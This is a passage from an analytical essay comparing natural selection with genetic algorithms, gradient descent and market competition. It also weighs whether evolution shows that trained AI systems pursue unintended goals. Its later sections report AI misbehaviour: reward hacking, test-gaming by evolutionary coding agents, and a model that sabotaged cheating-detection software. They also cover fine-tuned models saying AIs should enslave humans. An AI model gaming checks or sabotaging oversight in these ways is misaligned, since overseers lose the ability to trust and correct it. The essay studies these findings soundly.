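He also noticed that genetic algorithms lack a "killer instinct", meaning they can get close to the best solution without reaching it. Suppose scores can range from 0 to 100 and most of the population has reached 99 or more. A string that scores 100 then has only 0.012% more expected offspring than one that scores 99.988. In a population of 100 strings, chance easily outweighs a difference that small, just as genetic drift outweighs tiny fitness differences in a small population of organisms.

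This behaviour makes more sense if every trial counts. Holland had described genetic algorithms as a way of dividing trials between promising candidates and unexplored ones when the payoffs are uncertain and may change. A firm that experiments with the settings of a working factory has this problem, because it has to sell whatever the factory produces in the meantime. It would want a high total over all trials, so it would use few of them to look for a slightly better setting. De Jong thought Holland's account was the best available description of the basic algorithm, and that biologists likewise think of evolution as adapting to complicated, changing conditions. The process Holland described also resembles what Demski calls control.

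Engineers who want the best single answer modify the genetic algorithm. They keep a copy of the best candidate so far, rank candidates instead of using raw scores, or stretch the scores so that small differences matter. Natural selection doesn't keep a copy of the best organism so far. Lenski's laboratory still has earlier bacteria only because the researchers keep them in a freezer.

The way a string represents a solution also matters. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so these neighbouring numbers differ in every digit. If the best answer is 7 and the population consists of copies of 1000, every member is only one away from the best answer in value but needs four mutations to reach it. Engineers can choose a different code, in which neighbouring numbers always differ in only one digit. In organisms, the relation between genes and traits itself evolved.

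### No method is best for every problem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, for a finite set of candidates, search algorithms that never test the same candidate twice all perform equally well on average across every possible objective function. They called this the no-free-lunch theorem.

If three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible objective functions. Any method that tests two candidates will find a 1 in six of the eight cases, even if it uses the first score to choose the second candidate. The first score provides no information about the others, because all eight functions count equally.

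In most of the functions that the theorem averages over, similar candidates have unrelated scores, which is rarely true of real problems. A slightly longer wing usually works about as well as the original, so searching near a good design tends to turn up other good ones. Selection can therefore work well in nature without contradicting the theorem, but its success must depend partly on the landscape. The theorem also rules out the argument that an algorithm must be good at optimizing in general because it imitates evolution.

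Comparisons on particular problems support this caution. In *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms* (1995), Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg tested a simpler method that changes a single candidate at random and keeps each change that improves it. This method matched or beat genetic algorithms that other researchers had designed for two standard problems, one about a logic circuit and one about scheduling jobs on machines.

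The gap is much wider on smooth functions. *Some Genetic Algorithms Results* considers minimizing the sum of the squares of $n$ numbers. A method that measures the slope in each direction and then moves straight downhill needs $2n+3$ evaluations, or nine for three numbers. The evolutionary algorithms it surveys needed between 805 and 2,152 evaluations to reach three-digit accuracy. They did reasonably well on some harder functions with many peaks.

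Aiming directly at a goal is sometimes a poor way to reach it. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where the most direct route toward the exit was a dead end. When they rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. They then tried novelty search, which ignores the exit and rewards a robot for finishing far from where earlier robots finished. It solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, because later robots gained nothing from finishing in a dead end that earlier robots had already reached.

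Novelty search still selects by a score, but a behaviour's score falls once other robots have tried it. The method rarely succeeded when Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the outside, because robots could keep finding new places without ever approaching the exit. Like novelty search, natural selection doesn't aim at distant results, but it doesn't reward novelty as such.

### What engineered selection has produced

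Engineers at NASA used an evolutionary algorithm to design an antenna for three small satellites that flew in 2006. Each candidate was a list of instructions for building a bent wire, such as "extend by this length" or "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how well each antenna would send and receive signals in the required directions. The winning design looked like a crumpled paper clip. In tests, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional ones. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the team revised the scoring rule and evolved a suitable new design within about a month.

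Such programs can also produce high scores in ways their designers didn't want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects examples. In one, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for moving fast, and some evolved into tall towers that fell over. In another, a program playing a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board won by placing a mark extremely far away, which made its opponents run out of memory and crash. A program that researchers were evolving to sort lists returned an empty list, which the scoring rule accepted as sorted.

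The engineers wanted walking, good play and sorted data, but their scoring rules rewarded something slightly different. Natural selection has no intended result that a scoring rule could fail to capture. For example, the t-haplotype spreads in mice by disabling rival sperm. This harms the mice, but it doesn't exploit a mistake in anyone's specification.

Language models have made evolutionary search much more powerful. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer code. A user provides instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. The starting program should already work, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. Language models then propose changes to some of the better programs, the evaluator tests the results, and the system adds the best ones to a database. According to *Mathematical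 exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), this loop "mimics natural selection".

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system can prevent its programs from becoming too similar by using separate "islands" or MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each kind. The islands resemble the isolated groups in Wright's shifting balance theory.

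AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or tables of numbers. The method taught in schools needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut for two-by-two matrices, and applying it twice reduces the 64 to 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The saving is only 2%, but it compounds when a program splits a large matrix into blocks and reuses the method at every level. Matrices with about a million rows and columns would require ten levels, and the program would need 19% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method. Mathematicians already knew faster methods for extremely large matrices, but those are impractical at ordinary sizes.

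*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) later applied AlphaEvolve to the theoretical limit on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. Each candidate is an optimization program that runs for about five hours to find an upper bound on this limit. A new program starts from the best solution its parent found, whereas organisms seldom inherit what their parents learned.

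The mutations also differ from natural ones. A DNA mutation arises regardless of whether it would be useful, while a language model's edits reflect patterns in the code it was trained on, so they are much more likely than random edits to produce a working program. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve relies on what the model can already do, without training it on the target problem. A good result from such a system is therefore weak evidence of what selection can do with blind mutations.

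In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied how such systems make progress by recording 121 runs of four publicly available ones on 16 tasks in mathematics and programming. The most common kind of edit changed numerical constants, but edits that restructured a program, made it more efficient or brought in outside software were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Each run had 100 rounds, but the typical winning program was only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most rounds contributed no edit to it.

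Some of the gains also disappeared on the programming tasks, where the systems received scores from public tests but were judged on hidden ones. On one task, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Two of the four systems failed this way on at least 30% of the tasks the team checked them on. Selection avoided a similar problem in Rappeport and Nitzan's simulations because the complex formula that did best in any one generation was usually still rare, so complex formulas as a group spread slowly.

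### Gradient descent and learning from random trials

Engineers train most modern AI models by gradient descent, the method that the earlier program used to find the square root of two. A model may have billions of numerical parameters, and each step changes them all:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $L$ is the error, $\nabla L$ is the list of the error's slopes with respect to each parameter, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates these slopes at each step from a random sample of the training data.

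Backpropagation is an efficient way to calculate the slopes. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by $a$ and then multiplies the result by $b$. With $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and an input of 2, the intermediate value is 2 and the output is 6. If the correct output is 10, the squared error is 16. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards:

1. The slope of the error with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8.
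2. The output is $b$ times the intermediate value, so the slope for $b$ is −8 × 2 = −16.
3. The slope for the intermediate value is −8 × 3 = −24.
4. The intermediate value is $a$ times the input, so the slope for $a$ is −24 × 2 = −48.

With a step size of 0.01, $a$ becomes 1.48 and $b$ becomes 3.16. The output rises to 9.35 and the error falls from 16 to 0.42. In a large model, one backward pass finds the slopes for all the parameters and takes only a few times as much computation as producing the output.

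Evolution strategies can estimate the same slopes without looking inside the model. They create copies with slightly different parameters and compare the results. For the tiny model, four copies could look like this:

| $a$ | $b$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 10.11 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 22.85 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 13.10 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 19.54 |

The average error is 11.61 when $a$ is 1.1 and 21.19 when it is 0.9. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives an estimated slope of −47.9, close to the true value of −48. The same comparison for $b$ gives −15.8. In general, the algorithm draws a random list of changes $\varepsilon_i$ for each of $n$ copies, scales the changes by $\sigma$, and calculates

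$$\nabla L(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

In the first two rows of the table, $a$ and $b$ changed together, so those rows alone would give the same estimate, −63.7, for each. More trials separate their effects. A model with many parameters may need a great many trials, but Xin Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters using only 30 altered copies per step. Gradient descent had already done most of the training of those models.

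### When does selection follow a gradient?

A simple case shows why selection might approximate gradient descent. Suppose one parent produces offspring with tiny mutations in random directions, and the offspring with higher scores are more likely to survive. The survivors' mutations will then point toward higher scores on average. Several mathematical results make this connection more precise, each under its own assumptions.

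*Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) begins with an infinite population of a fixed set of types, each with constant fitness, and no mutation or drift. Under these assumptions, the replicator equation moves the population along the natural gradient of mean fitness. This is the direction of steepest ascent if we measure the distance between nearby populations with the formula Baez uses for the speed of change. By this measure, a change of one percentage point counts for more in a rare type, where it would also be easier to detect in a sample.

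This explains why the middle type gained most at first in the earlier example of three asexual types, where the best type was rare. Replacing the worst type with the best raises mean fitness by 1.41 per unit of ordinary distance, compared with 0.77 for the route selection takes. By the natural measure, the figures are 0.20 and 0.52. Selection therefore takes the steepest route only if we measure distance in a way that depends on which types are currently common.

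For traits that follow a bell curve, the result takes a form that breeders also use:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \Sigma\,\nabla_{\!\mu} F$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of average trait values, $F$ is mean fitness, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the traits vary and how they vary together. Suppose beak length has four times the variance of wing length, the two vary independently, and a small increase in either is equally beneficial. Beak length will then change four times as fast. An engineer sets the step size in gradient descent, but in selection the population's variation sets it, separately for each trait.

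Over longer periods, selection resembles Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to estimate how far away the optimum is. If the optimum is 2 units away and the variance and curvature are both 1, the population's average covers half of that distance in one unit of time and nine tenths in nine units. By then the variance has fallen from 1 to 0.1. Strong selection eventually leaves so few types that the bell-curve approximation fails, so Otwinowski and LaMont added artificial recombination to their algorithm. They also found that the algorithm worked better when it kept a record of the best candidate so far and centred new ones on it.

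Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, covers many more algorithms with a single formula:

$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = Mf + b + \xi$$

The force $f$ is the slope of performance, and the metric $M$ rescales the step in each direction. The bias $b$ includes momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, and $\xi$ is random noise. In plain gradient descent, $M$ is constant and there is no bias. Adam, which engineers often use to train neural networks, adjusts the scale for each parameter and adds momentum. In natural selection, $M$ is the variation in the population and $f$ is the slope of a regression of fitness on the trait. As the variation shrinks, this slope approaches an ordinary gradient.

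Apart from the noise term, which Frank adds separately, his formula is like the Price equation it comes from, "simply a notational partition of change". It therefore needs few assumptions, but it can't show that selection improves anything. In the population of cooperators and defectors, the variance in cooperation was 0.25 and the slope of relative fitness was −0.222. Their product, −0.056, is exactly the change in the share of cooperators, which fell from 0.500 to 0.444. The formula holds here even though mean fitness fell.

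In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that Frank's formula classifies algorithms without showing which biological process could carry them out. Grimmer starts from a specific population instead. Its members reproduce asexually, and their genotypes are lists of numbers that can vary continuously. Mutations follow a bell curve and occur regardless of their effects. Fitness may vary randomly between generations, but it can't depend on how common other types are.

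Grimmer then follows one lineage whose members differ only slightly. In the simplest version, its average genotype $\phi$ changes by

$$\Delta\phi = V\,\nabla\log \mathcal{F}(\phi) + \xi$$

where $V$ is the variance within the lineage and $\mathcal{F}$ is fitness. Mutation keeps increasing the variance, which would eventually make the approximation fail, so Grimmer repeatedly picks a random part of the lineage and follows only that. Suppose the variance is 0.04, mutation adds 0.01 per generation, and the slope of log fitness is 2. The average moves by 0.08 and the variance rises to 0.05. Choosing a part with a variance of 0.04 shifts the average again by a random amount, whose variance must be 0.01. This shift plays the role of drift.

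Stochastic gradient descent and several versions of Newton's method and natural gradient descent fit this description when their noise is the right size. Random changes in fitness between generations correspond to the random samples of training data. Adam fits only after a change to its momentum term. Grimmer's result shows that these algorithms can simulate an imaginable population, but real populations needn't resemble it. The drift also arises only from choosing which descendants to follow. Unlike a real population, the simulated one as a whole changes without chance.

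### Where natural populations differ

Selection acts on whole organisms, so a birth or death doesn't measure each gene's effect separately. If a bacterium has one helpful mutation and one harmful one, selection can only spread or remove them together, as in the first two rows of the table, where $a$ and $b$ changed at the same time. Backpropagation would calculate a separate slope for each mutation.

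Recombination partly solves this problem because it places an allele alongside many different alleles at other loci, so its average effect matters more than the alleles it first appeared with. But recombination also violates Grimmer's assumptions. Asexual lineages can't exchange genes, so we can follow each one separately and add up the results. This doesn't work in a sexual population, where mean fitness may fall even though every genotype's fitness is constant, as in the two-locus example. Otwinowski and LaMont note that recombination preserves the pattern of variation built up by selection only if genes at different loci don't interact.

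Genes also change in discrete steps, so there may be no gradient to follow. The mutation M182T raised antibiotic resistance only when another mutation was already present. Grimmer answers that biologists have long modelled traits such as size with continuous mathematics. That works well for traits shaped by many genes, each with a small effect, but much less well for a few mutations in one enzyme.

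Gradient descent also has only one set of parameters at a time, while a population can split. De Jong observed that a basic genetic algorithm usually crowds onto one peak even when others exist, because crowding doesn't lower any individual's score. In the earlier model of water fleas, crowding did lower fitness, and the population split into two groups, which a single average can't describe.

Finally, the score may change because the population changes. Grimmer and Otwinowski and LaMont exclude this possibility by assuming that fitness doesn't depend on the frequencies of types. Without that assumption, strategies can replace one another in a cycle, as they do among the lizards. Some engineered systems also cycle. If two programs learn by playing rock-paper-scissors against each other, their strategies can keep cycling even when each program follows its own gradient correctly, because every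 change in one program alters the other's objective.

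## What does evolution show about AI systems produced by training?

The comparison between selection and gradient descent also appears in a well-known argument about the dangers of AI. It concerns what a trained system will pursue in situations that its training didn't include, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans don't pursue inclusive fitness. Many use contraception, for example.
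3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the relevant respect.
4. An AI system trained on one goal may therefore come to pursue another.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called a training process such as gradient descent the base optimizer. If it produces a system that itself searches for good plans, they call that system a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. In their example from evolution, natural selection is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers, while plants only follow rules that selection produced. Because people make plans, they can do things none of their ancestors did, such as building computers, and they can decide not to have children.

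One AI example is an agent trained to find doors in mazes. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first agent goes to a door and the second goes to the furniture.

Hubinger and colleagues call evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on it more in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes how they use evolution as a cautionary tale against the idea that selecting for friendly behaviour produces friendly AI. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty things led them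 to eat healthily but now leads us to Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to fail similarly when their circumstances change.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a trained system may pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for, and one case is enough to show that. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it probably will, which requires the case to be representative, so the details of the first three premises matter much more to their argument.

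### Was fitness the target?

Kaj Sotala objected in 2023 that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not the target of selection. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 36 with two pale alleles, 48 with one pale and one dark, and 16 with two dark. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third, and each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies. A pale allele then leaves 45 copies on average and a dark one 32.5. These numbers are the alleles' fitnesses, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing the moths for fitness. The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the selecting by eating the moths they could see.

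The favoured trait can also change. Dark moths spread in England when factories blackened the towns, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. In some bacteria the changes form a cycle. Making a toxin and its antidote is an advantage while most neighbours are vulnerable. Once every neighbour has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria stop making it. The antidote is then a waste of energy too, and when bacteria lose it, the toxin becomes useful again.

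One reply is that in both periods the colour that hid moths from birds spread, so "survival and reproduction" is a better description of what selection favoured than any colour is. In the breeder's case, the preference for paleness came first and determined which moths reproduced.

Another reply is that some AI systems also learn from a shifting score. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training strengthens those that lead to high reward. When a Go program such as AlphaGo trains against copies of itself, a tactic that beats weak copies stops earning reward once later copies can counter it. Sotala answers that the program is always rewarded for winning, whereas selection favours bacteria first for making a toxin and then for not making it. However, what counts as a winning position also depends on the opponent. The reply works well for systems that train against each other,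 which can cycle as the bacteria do, but it is less relevant to a language model learning to predict a fixed collection of text.

The argument requires only that genes for human desires spread because those desires helped their carriers, or their carriers' relatives, leave descendants in past conditions. That could be true even if mean fitness fell and no fixed score rose, so the word "optimized" is unnecessary here. Omitting it also avoids suggesting that evolution set humans a task and they failed it.

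Whether humans turned out as selection favoured also depends on how we describe what it favoured. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, points out that we say farmers breed cows for milk, although one could insist that they breed them for fitness. By the same standard, selection favoured humans who found mates, gathered food, made allies and avoided disease, and people still want to do these things. Humans have the favoured trait if we describe it as a taste for sweet food, but not if we describe it as healthy eating. Nobody intended either result, so there is no intention to tell us which description to use. Developers do intend a particular result, and we can judge by that intention that the agent in the maze learned the wrong goal.

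### Do people still want what selection favoured?

Hardly anyone tries to spread their alleles as widely as possible. A man trying to do so would donate as much sperm as clinics would accept. But Sotala thinks contraception is a poor example of a break with the past, because sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children. People also had to want children and look after them, and parents limited their families long before modern contraception, often by infanticide. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed roughly a fifth of their children. Anthropologists who studied the Ayoreo of Bolivia in the 1980s recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Farmers, whose children could soon help with the work, had larger families. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of people had no children and wanted none.

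Defenders of the argument can accept all this, since their point is that the old desires now have different effects, not that people have acquired new ones. In countries where women have 1.5 children on average, each generation would be nearly 30% smaller than the last if there were no migration, although people in many of these countries could afford to raise more children.

Some critics answer that humans with a much stronger drive to reproduce might never have built the industrial civilization that let the population grow so large. They may be right, but total population is the wrong measure because selection favours alleles that leave more copies than their rivals. A population can grow while most of its members have far fewer children than they could raise.

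Sotala later accepted that a desire keeps operating even when it no longer has the effect that made it spread, so behaviour may drift an unknown distance from what selection favoured. He rejected the stronger claim that behaviour will drift so far that the original goal becomes unrecognizable. Human behaviour seems to support him, since most people still want children and care for them.

The pessimist and the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* also disagree about how much a small drift in an AI's goals would matter. The pessimist supposes that humans could survive only if the AI's goals were right to 100 bits of precision, which goals chosen at random would have about one chance in 10³⁰ of achieving. The optimist thinks an approximate match might preserve much of what we care about. Human evolution can't settle this, because it doesn't matter whether people do what natural selection favors.

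A defender can also point out that some desires, such as curiosity, altruism and fear of death, are abstract and aren't tied to particular actions. For most of history, people with these desires eradicated no diseases, and then people with the same desires eradicated smallpox. Whether a system is an "optimizer" in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, meaning that it searches, matters here. An agent with a fixed habit of approaching red things might walk up to red furniture, but an agent that could plan might find paint and make other things red. Goals can diverge without any internal search, but planning lets a system pursue the wrong goal in ways that nobody saw during training.

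### Does training work as evolution did?

For Yudkowsky and Soares, the resemblance that matters is that gradient descent and natural selection both respond to behaviour and not to the reasons behind it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from their book's online supplement, calls them optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". We could replace "optimizers" with "processes" without weakening this point. The resemblance matters because two different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training, as in the red doors example.

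Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the comparison should match a training run to one person's lifetime of learning rather than to evolution. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process, including the rewards that guide it, but what a brain learns comes from the person's experience. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes a single step. Pope therefore treats an ancestral human and someone who grows up in a modern city as products of different "training runs", not as the same trained system in two environments.

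In the maze example, developers train an agent with red doors and then put the same agent in mazes with blue doors. The human case is more like using the same learning method to train a new agent in mazes with blue doors. We would expect the two agents to behave differently, and the difference wouldn't show that either had carried a wrong goal into a new environment.

Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that this isn't reassuring, because if a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its training, developers who keep changing those details can't assume that the goals will stay the same. This is a fair warning about AI, but in giving it Mowshowitz concedes much of Pope's point about evolution. The worry is based on how sensitive training is to its data, which researchers can study without appealing to evolution.

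Other writers have proposed comparisons that they think are closer to AI training.

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Learning within a lifetime | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Allele frequencies | Allele frequencies | One brain | One model's parameters |
| What decides which changes last | Survival and reproduction | Mainly the breeder's choices | Prediction errors and inborn rewards | Developers' data and scoring rules |
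| How often feedback comes | Once a generation | Once a generation | Continually | At every training step |
| Who chooses the environment | Nobody | The breeder | Partly parents and society | The developers |

Selective breeding resembles training because someone chooses both the traits and the conditions. Dogs are the usual example. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects that if we bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, they would remain roughly loyal even as they became smarter than us.

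The pessimist replies with breeding experiments that went wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate each other's larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that reduced their neighbours' laying. The optimist thinks a careful breeder could have foreseen this, because bullying is a simple way for a hen to outdo her neighbours. The geneticist William Muir later avoided the problem by selecting whole cages of hens instead of individuals.

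Dogs are weak evidence about very capable systems, however, since no dog has ever been able to overpower society. A superintelligent dog might also love the idea of an owner more than any actual human, and replace us with owners who fit that idea better. On the other hand, breeding is cruder than training, because breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter at each step. The optimist adds that selection filters only for alleles that persist, and many odd motives could help alleles persist, while a language model has to match billions of examples.

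Pessimists answer that after a model has learned to imitate text, developers apply reinforcement learning, which may score only the final result of a long task. Optimists reply that developers often penalize the model for straying far from what it learned from text, and that a little reinforcement learning on top of imitation is fairly safe. This reply is weaker when more of a model's skill comes from reinforcement learning.

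Pope prefers to compare training with learning within a lifetime. A brain, like a neural network, makes many small changes in response to errors and rewards, so what people come to value may be a better guide than evolution to how rewards shape an AI system's goals. But parents can't choose a child's inborn rewards, which can make cheating and bullying feel good, whereas developers can decline to reward such behavior.

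Humans and language models also differ in what they can understand about the goals they were shaped to serve. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until 1964, and it's hard to see how genes could have built it into a newborn's motives. A language model can explain both inclusive fitness and what its developers want. Yudkowsky and Soares object in their supplement that a system can understand friendliness, and predict what friendly people would do, without being friendly. They are right, but this leaves developers with a different problem. They have to get the model to act on a concept it already has, whereas evolution couldn't have motivated humans with a concept they lacked.

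### Would capabilities jump?

Human abilities have grown enormously in the last 50,000 years, though our biology has changed little, and some writers expect AI systems to make a similar leap during training. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for a sudden and general gain in an AI's abilities after which the methods that had kept its behaviour safe no longer work.

This conclusion is separate from the one about goals. The agent that walks up to red furniture has the wrong goal but no new abilities, and a system could suddenly become much more capable and still do what its developers intended. Someone who predicts a sharp left turn therefore has to argue separately for the jump in capability and for the failure of control.

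Pope explains the jump in human capabilities by culture. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, so the next generation gets almost nothing from its billion or so learning updates. If humans pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, that equals about 120,000 updates per generation, compared with evolution's one. Pope argues that AI developers have no similar gain available, because they already put most of their computation into training a single large model. He mentions a method that gave an inner learning process 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and a later study that got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner process.

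Jan Kulveit replied in 2023 that this account of human history is speculative. Other animals also pass on information, through teaching, imitation and the dams that beavers leave behind. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same, which suggests that monkeys have a substantial capacity for imitation. If just passing on more information had been so valuable, it's puzzling that animals didn't evolve to do it much sooner. Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have been a new kind of evolutionary search, which found fire, language and trade. A reader objected that beaver dams and imitation convey far less information than speech, which can also explain why something works.

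Kulveit's reply weakens Pope's claim that we understand the jump in human capabilities well enough to set it aside. It doesn't show that AI will make a similar jump, and Kulveit is sceptical of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution.

Mowshowitz argues more generally that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, we would surely find that reassuring about AI, so what actually happened must be at least some evidence for concern. Pope answers that culture would have produced the jump in human capabilities whether or not jumps are a general feature of learning systems.

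To put numbers on this disagreement, suppose we start out 50% confident that jumps are a general feature, and that a general tendency would have made the human jump 99% likely. If the jump was 90% likely without such a tendency, observing it should raise our confidence only to 52%. If it was 20% likely, our confidence should rise to 83%. Mowshowitz is right that the human jump is some evidence of a general tendency, but if Pope's explanation is correct, it is close to none.

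Pope still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. Mowshowitz considers both to be close parallels to humans teaching each other. Whether or not the parallels are close, researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research without relying on what happened 50,000 years ago.

The word "optimizer" caused confusion in this part of the dispute. Pope used "inner optimizer" for the brain's learning process, while Hubinger and colleagues' term refers to a trained system that searches for plans. Mowshowitz later acknowledged that he had probably confused the two. Calling them "learning process" and "planner" would have distinguished them.

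### What do trained models do outside their training?

Researchers can now test the conclusion about goals directly. In a study released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The original model gave no such answers to the selected questions. Training on the same code had almost no such effect when the user in the examples asked for the flawed code for a computer security class.

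Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used more realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and when later asked to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the software in 12% of runs. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

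In both experiments, researchers changed the apparent meaning of the trained behaviour while keeping the behaviour itself much the same, and the model behaved differently elsewhere. This is good evidence that the rewarded behaviour doesn't by itself determine what a model will do in new situations. It isn't evidence that the models have a stored objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The experimenters also chose training data and tests that were likely to reveal problems.

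Training also often teaches exactly what developers want. *The Standard Analogy* cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 can equal 2. Researchers examined the inside of the network and found that it had learned a real method for modular addition. The pessimist accepts the result but denies that we can learn much about goals from it, because a simple rule that fits all the examples will probably work for larger numbers too.

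The experiments have largely replaced evolution as an existence proof, and they also show things that the comparison didn't predict. Natural selection has no equivalent of telling a model that cheating is acceptable, and people who write bad code don't usually become hostile to humanity, as some models trained to write it have. Evolution may still be useful evidence about how a system would behave once it had become far more capable than anything in its training, which experiments can't yet test directly. But it offers only one such case, and Pope's distinction between the learning process and what it learns applies there too. Evolution is therefore a reason to keep testing models as they become more capable, but a poor basis for estimating how far their goals will drift.

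## What does market competition select for?

Economists have long used natural selection to defend their assumption that firms maximize profit. Critics objected that managers lack the information and tools to work out which choices would maximize profit. The usual answer is the market selection hypothesis, according to which competition removes firms that don't maximize profit and traders with inaccurate beliefs, whatever anyone intends. Some people argue on similar grounds that competition will favour AI systems with dangerous traits.

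### Making a profit and maximizing it

Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), made the weaker claim that firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, so a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Someone wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Alchian also thought that "maximize profit" was useless advice under uncertainty, because each plan offers a range of possible profits. A manager may have to choose between a risky plan with a high average profit and a safer plan with a lower one, and neither is simply the maximum.

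To show that selection can work without foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they chose at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be driving. Long survival can also be due to luck. Suppose two million people pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. Around a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and around ten after a thousand. A firm's great age is therefore not evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started. Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, concludes that Alchian's reasoning owes more to statistical mechanics than to biology.

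Milton Friedman made the stronger claim in 1953. He wrote that a business that behaves as if it were maximizing its returns will prosper and expand, while one that doesn't will lose resources and can survive only if outsiders supply more. He concluded that economists could accept profit maximization as a summary of the conditions for survival. This is close to MAX-C, with firms in place of organisms. But Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that selection can work only on behaviour that some firm already shows, so it can't favour profit maximizers if no firm maximizes profit.

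Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that selection can spread a behaviour only if firms retain it. Suppose one pricing rule makes a firm's capital grow by 10% a year, another produces no growth, and the firms using each rule start with half of the capital. If firms never change their rules, those using the better rule hold 87% of the capital after 20 years. If every firm instead chooses its rule by coin toss each year, those using the better rule hold about half of the capital every year, even though firms grow in the years they use it.

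Firms have lasting routines and copy successful rivals, but an imitator may not know which of a rival's routines made it successful. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) call the comparison with biology "simply opaque" about what corresponds to genetic inheritance. They therefore study only how markets move wealth between people whose decision rules stay fixed.

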